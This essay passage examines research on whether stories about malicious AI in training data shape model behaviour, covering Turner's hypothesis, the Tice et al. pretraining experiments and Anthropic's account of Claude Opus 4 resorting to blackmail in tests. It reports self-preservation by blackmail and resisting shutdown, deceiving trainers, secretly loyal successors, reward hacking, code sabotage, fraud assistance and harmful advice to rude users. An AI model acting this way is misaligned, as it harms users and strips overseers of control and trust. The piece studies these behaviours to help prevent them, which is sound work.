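Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, is more interested in who benefits from the speculation. He describes an industry that uses the cultural legacy of science fiction to habitually overpromise. In his account, institutes that study the hazards of AI help the companies by spreading the same speculation, and the press sensationalizes it. Generations of engineers grew up on science fiction, and he thinks it can make certain ideas seem established whether or not they are sound. He also objects that scholars of existential risk would rather think about AI than about calamities for which there is plenty of evidence.

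Grba gives good reasons to distrust what a company says about its own products, whether it promises salvation or warns of doom. He is less convincing about Bostrom. He sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would come up with the idea of domination and adopt it as its ultimate purpose, but in Bostrom's argument, power is a means to the goal the software already has. A commercial motive also can't explain away the July hacking incident, which a government institute found in its own tests and which embarrassed the company that made the model.

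### Turner's hypothesis

According to *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), analyses of the training data of open models such as Meta's LLaMA have found a "massive preponderance" of fiction, but computer scientists have no real theory of how it affects the models.

Alexander Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, published *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* in March 2025. It suggests that a model that learns to predict text saying powerful AI will have bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals itself, even if nobody intends this. Anthropic compares language models to actors or authors who can produce a vast range of characters, real and fictional, one of which is the assistant that users talk to. When developers tell a model that it is an AI, it has to infer how an AI behaves, and much of what people have written about that describes machines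 that lie, kill or refuse to be switched off.

A small experiment shows that a model can pick up behavior from descriptions of an AI. Researchers trained a model on sentences stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they later told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, although they had given it no examples of doing so. Something similar seems to have happened unintentionally at Anthropic, which had published transcripts of an AI deceiving its trainers. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of that deceptive AI during training, and that Anthropic thought the model had probably read the transcripts.

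Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was likely real. He was struck by how closely the misconduct of real models matched what people had predicted online. The predictions may simply have been right, researchers may look only for what they expect, or the predictions may have helped cause the misconduct. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train similar models on different text about AI and compare them.

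### The pretraining experiments

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable values, which is small by current standards. Every model learned first from 500 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one) and then from another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text.

They prepared four versions. They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including villains like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed about 9 per cent of the web text, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. They trained the third and fourth on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents. In one set of documents, AIs in difficult situations did the wrong thing, and in the other they considered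 doing the wrong thing but did the right thing. The documents included research papers, news articles, passages of science fiction and film summaries.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the AI is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread to them.

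Finally, all four models went through the same training as assistants. They imitated about two million example conversations and then learned from 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last column gives the results for questions that the documents covered, when the model was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Covered questions, before assistant training | Other questions, before assistant training | Covered questions, after assistant training |
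|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had a large effect, which extended to questions without matching documents and lasted through the later training. They also lowered average scores on general tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to other questions. After assistant training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier to remove in later training.

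The result was different when the researchers added bad examples only in the last tenth of the main training. The model then chose the bad option 67 per cent of the time before assistant training and 42 per cent after it, compared with 34 per cent for ordinary text. It was trained on about a tenth as many of the artificial documents as the model that got them throughout. This is the best evidence in the study that text about bad AIs can make a finished assistant behave worse.

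The results for ordinary text are harder to interpret. With two options, a model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so a score of 45 might reflect random choice more than a preference for harmful answers. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to choose the answer in a particular position, regardless of its content. Since each question appeared in both orders, that tendency pushes the score towards 50. Some of the gap between 45 and 31 per cent may therefore have nothing to do with the text about AI in the training data.

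In a further experiment, Tice and colleagues tested two kinds of fiction. They rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, and wrote other stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets worked much less well than the documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. Novels are mostly scenery, plot and other characters, and an AI's loyalty to Huck may not teach a small model much about refusing to deceive its developers. The high-stakes documents also resembled the test more closely. If kind machines in novels teach so little, evil ones may not teach much either, at least to models of this size.

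The experiments measured which answer a model picks, not what it does over a long task. They also left out the trial-and-error training that companies now use heavily, so they can't show whether the effect would persist after it.

### What Anthropic blames

Anthropic has gone furthest in blaming stories for an AI system's behaviour. In a statement on X, reproduced in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, the company traced Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail in tests in 2025 to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

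The research behind the statement is worded more cautiously. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it hadn't prepared the model to act on its own with access to email. In their view, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They write that these expectations "most likely" came from science fiction. As evidence, they report that a Claude model behaved worse in one of these tests when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character that its safety training had shaped.

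They then tried to change the expectations by training models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on invented stories about AIs that live up to it. The stories were not about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated what the AI was thinking and why. In one experiment the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments, improvements from the constitution documents lasted through trial-and-error training.

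Stories worked for Anthropic although they had failed for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because Anthropic wrote its stories to show an AI's reasons and used much larger models. Including reasons also helped elsewhere in Anthropic's study, where training a model on examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent, and adding the AI's ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to 3 per cent.

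The success of good stories as a remedy doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because they might help whatever the cause. To test that explanation, Anthropic would have to remove the science fiction from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it still blackmailed anyone, which would be very expensive. The website Silicon Canals, which had reported science fiction as a proven cause, published a correction on 3 October 2026. It also pointed out that later Claude models may have read about the blackmail test, which makes their near-perfect scores on it hard to interpret.

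Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that the model behaved worse when it said that the situation was real. This finding is compatible with the diagnosis. Characters in thrillers also treat their situation as real, so a model can follow a pattern it has learned from fiction without thinking that it is in a story.

A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article raised a more basic objection. The writer argued that AIs behave badly in fiction for the same reason they would in reality, which is that resisting shutdown and gaining power are sensible steps towards many goals. On this view, removing the stories would change nothing. The experiments of Tice and colleagues are evidence against this for present models, since the same small model made very different choices depending on the text it was trained on. But a much more capable planner could still work out the advantages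 of staying switched on without being trained on stories about HAL.

Much of the recent misconduct also looks little like science fiction. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Mythos 5 invented fake identities to finish a hacking exercise, and its pursuit of the task explains this without any influence from fiction. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

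The documents a model is trained on may still affect what it learns from cheating. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. The wider misconduct disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. It also disappeared when they asked the model to cheat, so that cheating no longer implied a malicious character. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

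### Which characters a model copies

A model can also learn from human characters, who make up most of the characters in fiction. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) tested this with 6,000 short stories about helpful people giving advice, none of which contain an AI. In 100 of them, someone insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training on these stories, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9 per cent of the rude conversations.

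The trained assistant was much more likely to pick up habits from characters who resembled it. In another set of stories, helpful characters began talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters began talking about crows. The researchers also ran the experiment with the two habits swapped. The assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent. If this holds for ordinary fiction, HAL may be a more dangerous influence than the Terminator, because he is courteous and competent until the crew plan to disconnect him.

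Models also picked up attitudes that characters showed only through body language. In one set of stories, the helpers disliked working on spreadsheets and liked comforting people in trouble. In another set, these preferences were reversed. The helpers gave good advice whether or not they liked the task. When researchers offered the models a choice between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task, they chose the spreadsheet 43 per cent of the time after training on neutral stories, 16 per cent after stories whose helpers liked comforting people, and 66 per cent after stories whose helpers disliked it. Training on stories about characters who comfort people well but don't enjoy it can therefore make a model less likely to choose that work. The tests measured only task choice, and disliking a task is different from being indifferent to the welfare of the person it helps.

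The researchers trained finished models on thousands of similar stories just before testing them, which is very different from including one novel among trillions of tokens. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of artificial documents to the web text, equal to nearly 40,000 novels of 100,000 words each. So no single author needs to worry about corrupting a model. Readers who discussed Turner's essay made the same point about self-censorship, and one feared that people would use his idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warns about AI.

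The responsibility falls on the companies, which choose their models' training data. They could remove stories about bad AIs, label them as bad examples so that the model learns to tell the difference, or add many more stories about good AIs. On present evidence, adding good examples works better than removing bad ones. It also leaves people free to write about the danger. The examples that worked for Tice and colleagues often mention the danger too, since the AI in them considers doing harm and decides against it.

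*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic expects the problem to get much worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because what people have written about such AIs is far more negative. A model that sees itself as an office assistant can learn from millions of decent people, but there are few decent superintelligences to learn from besides Banks's Minds.
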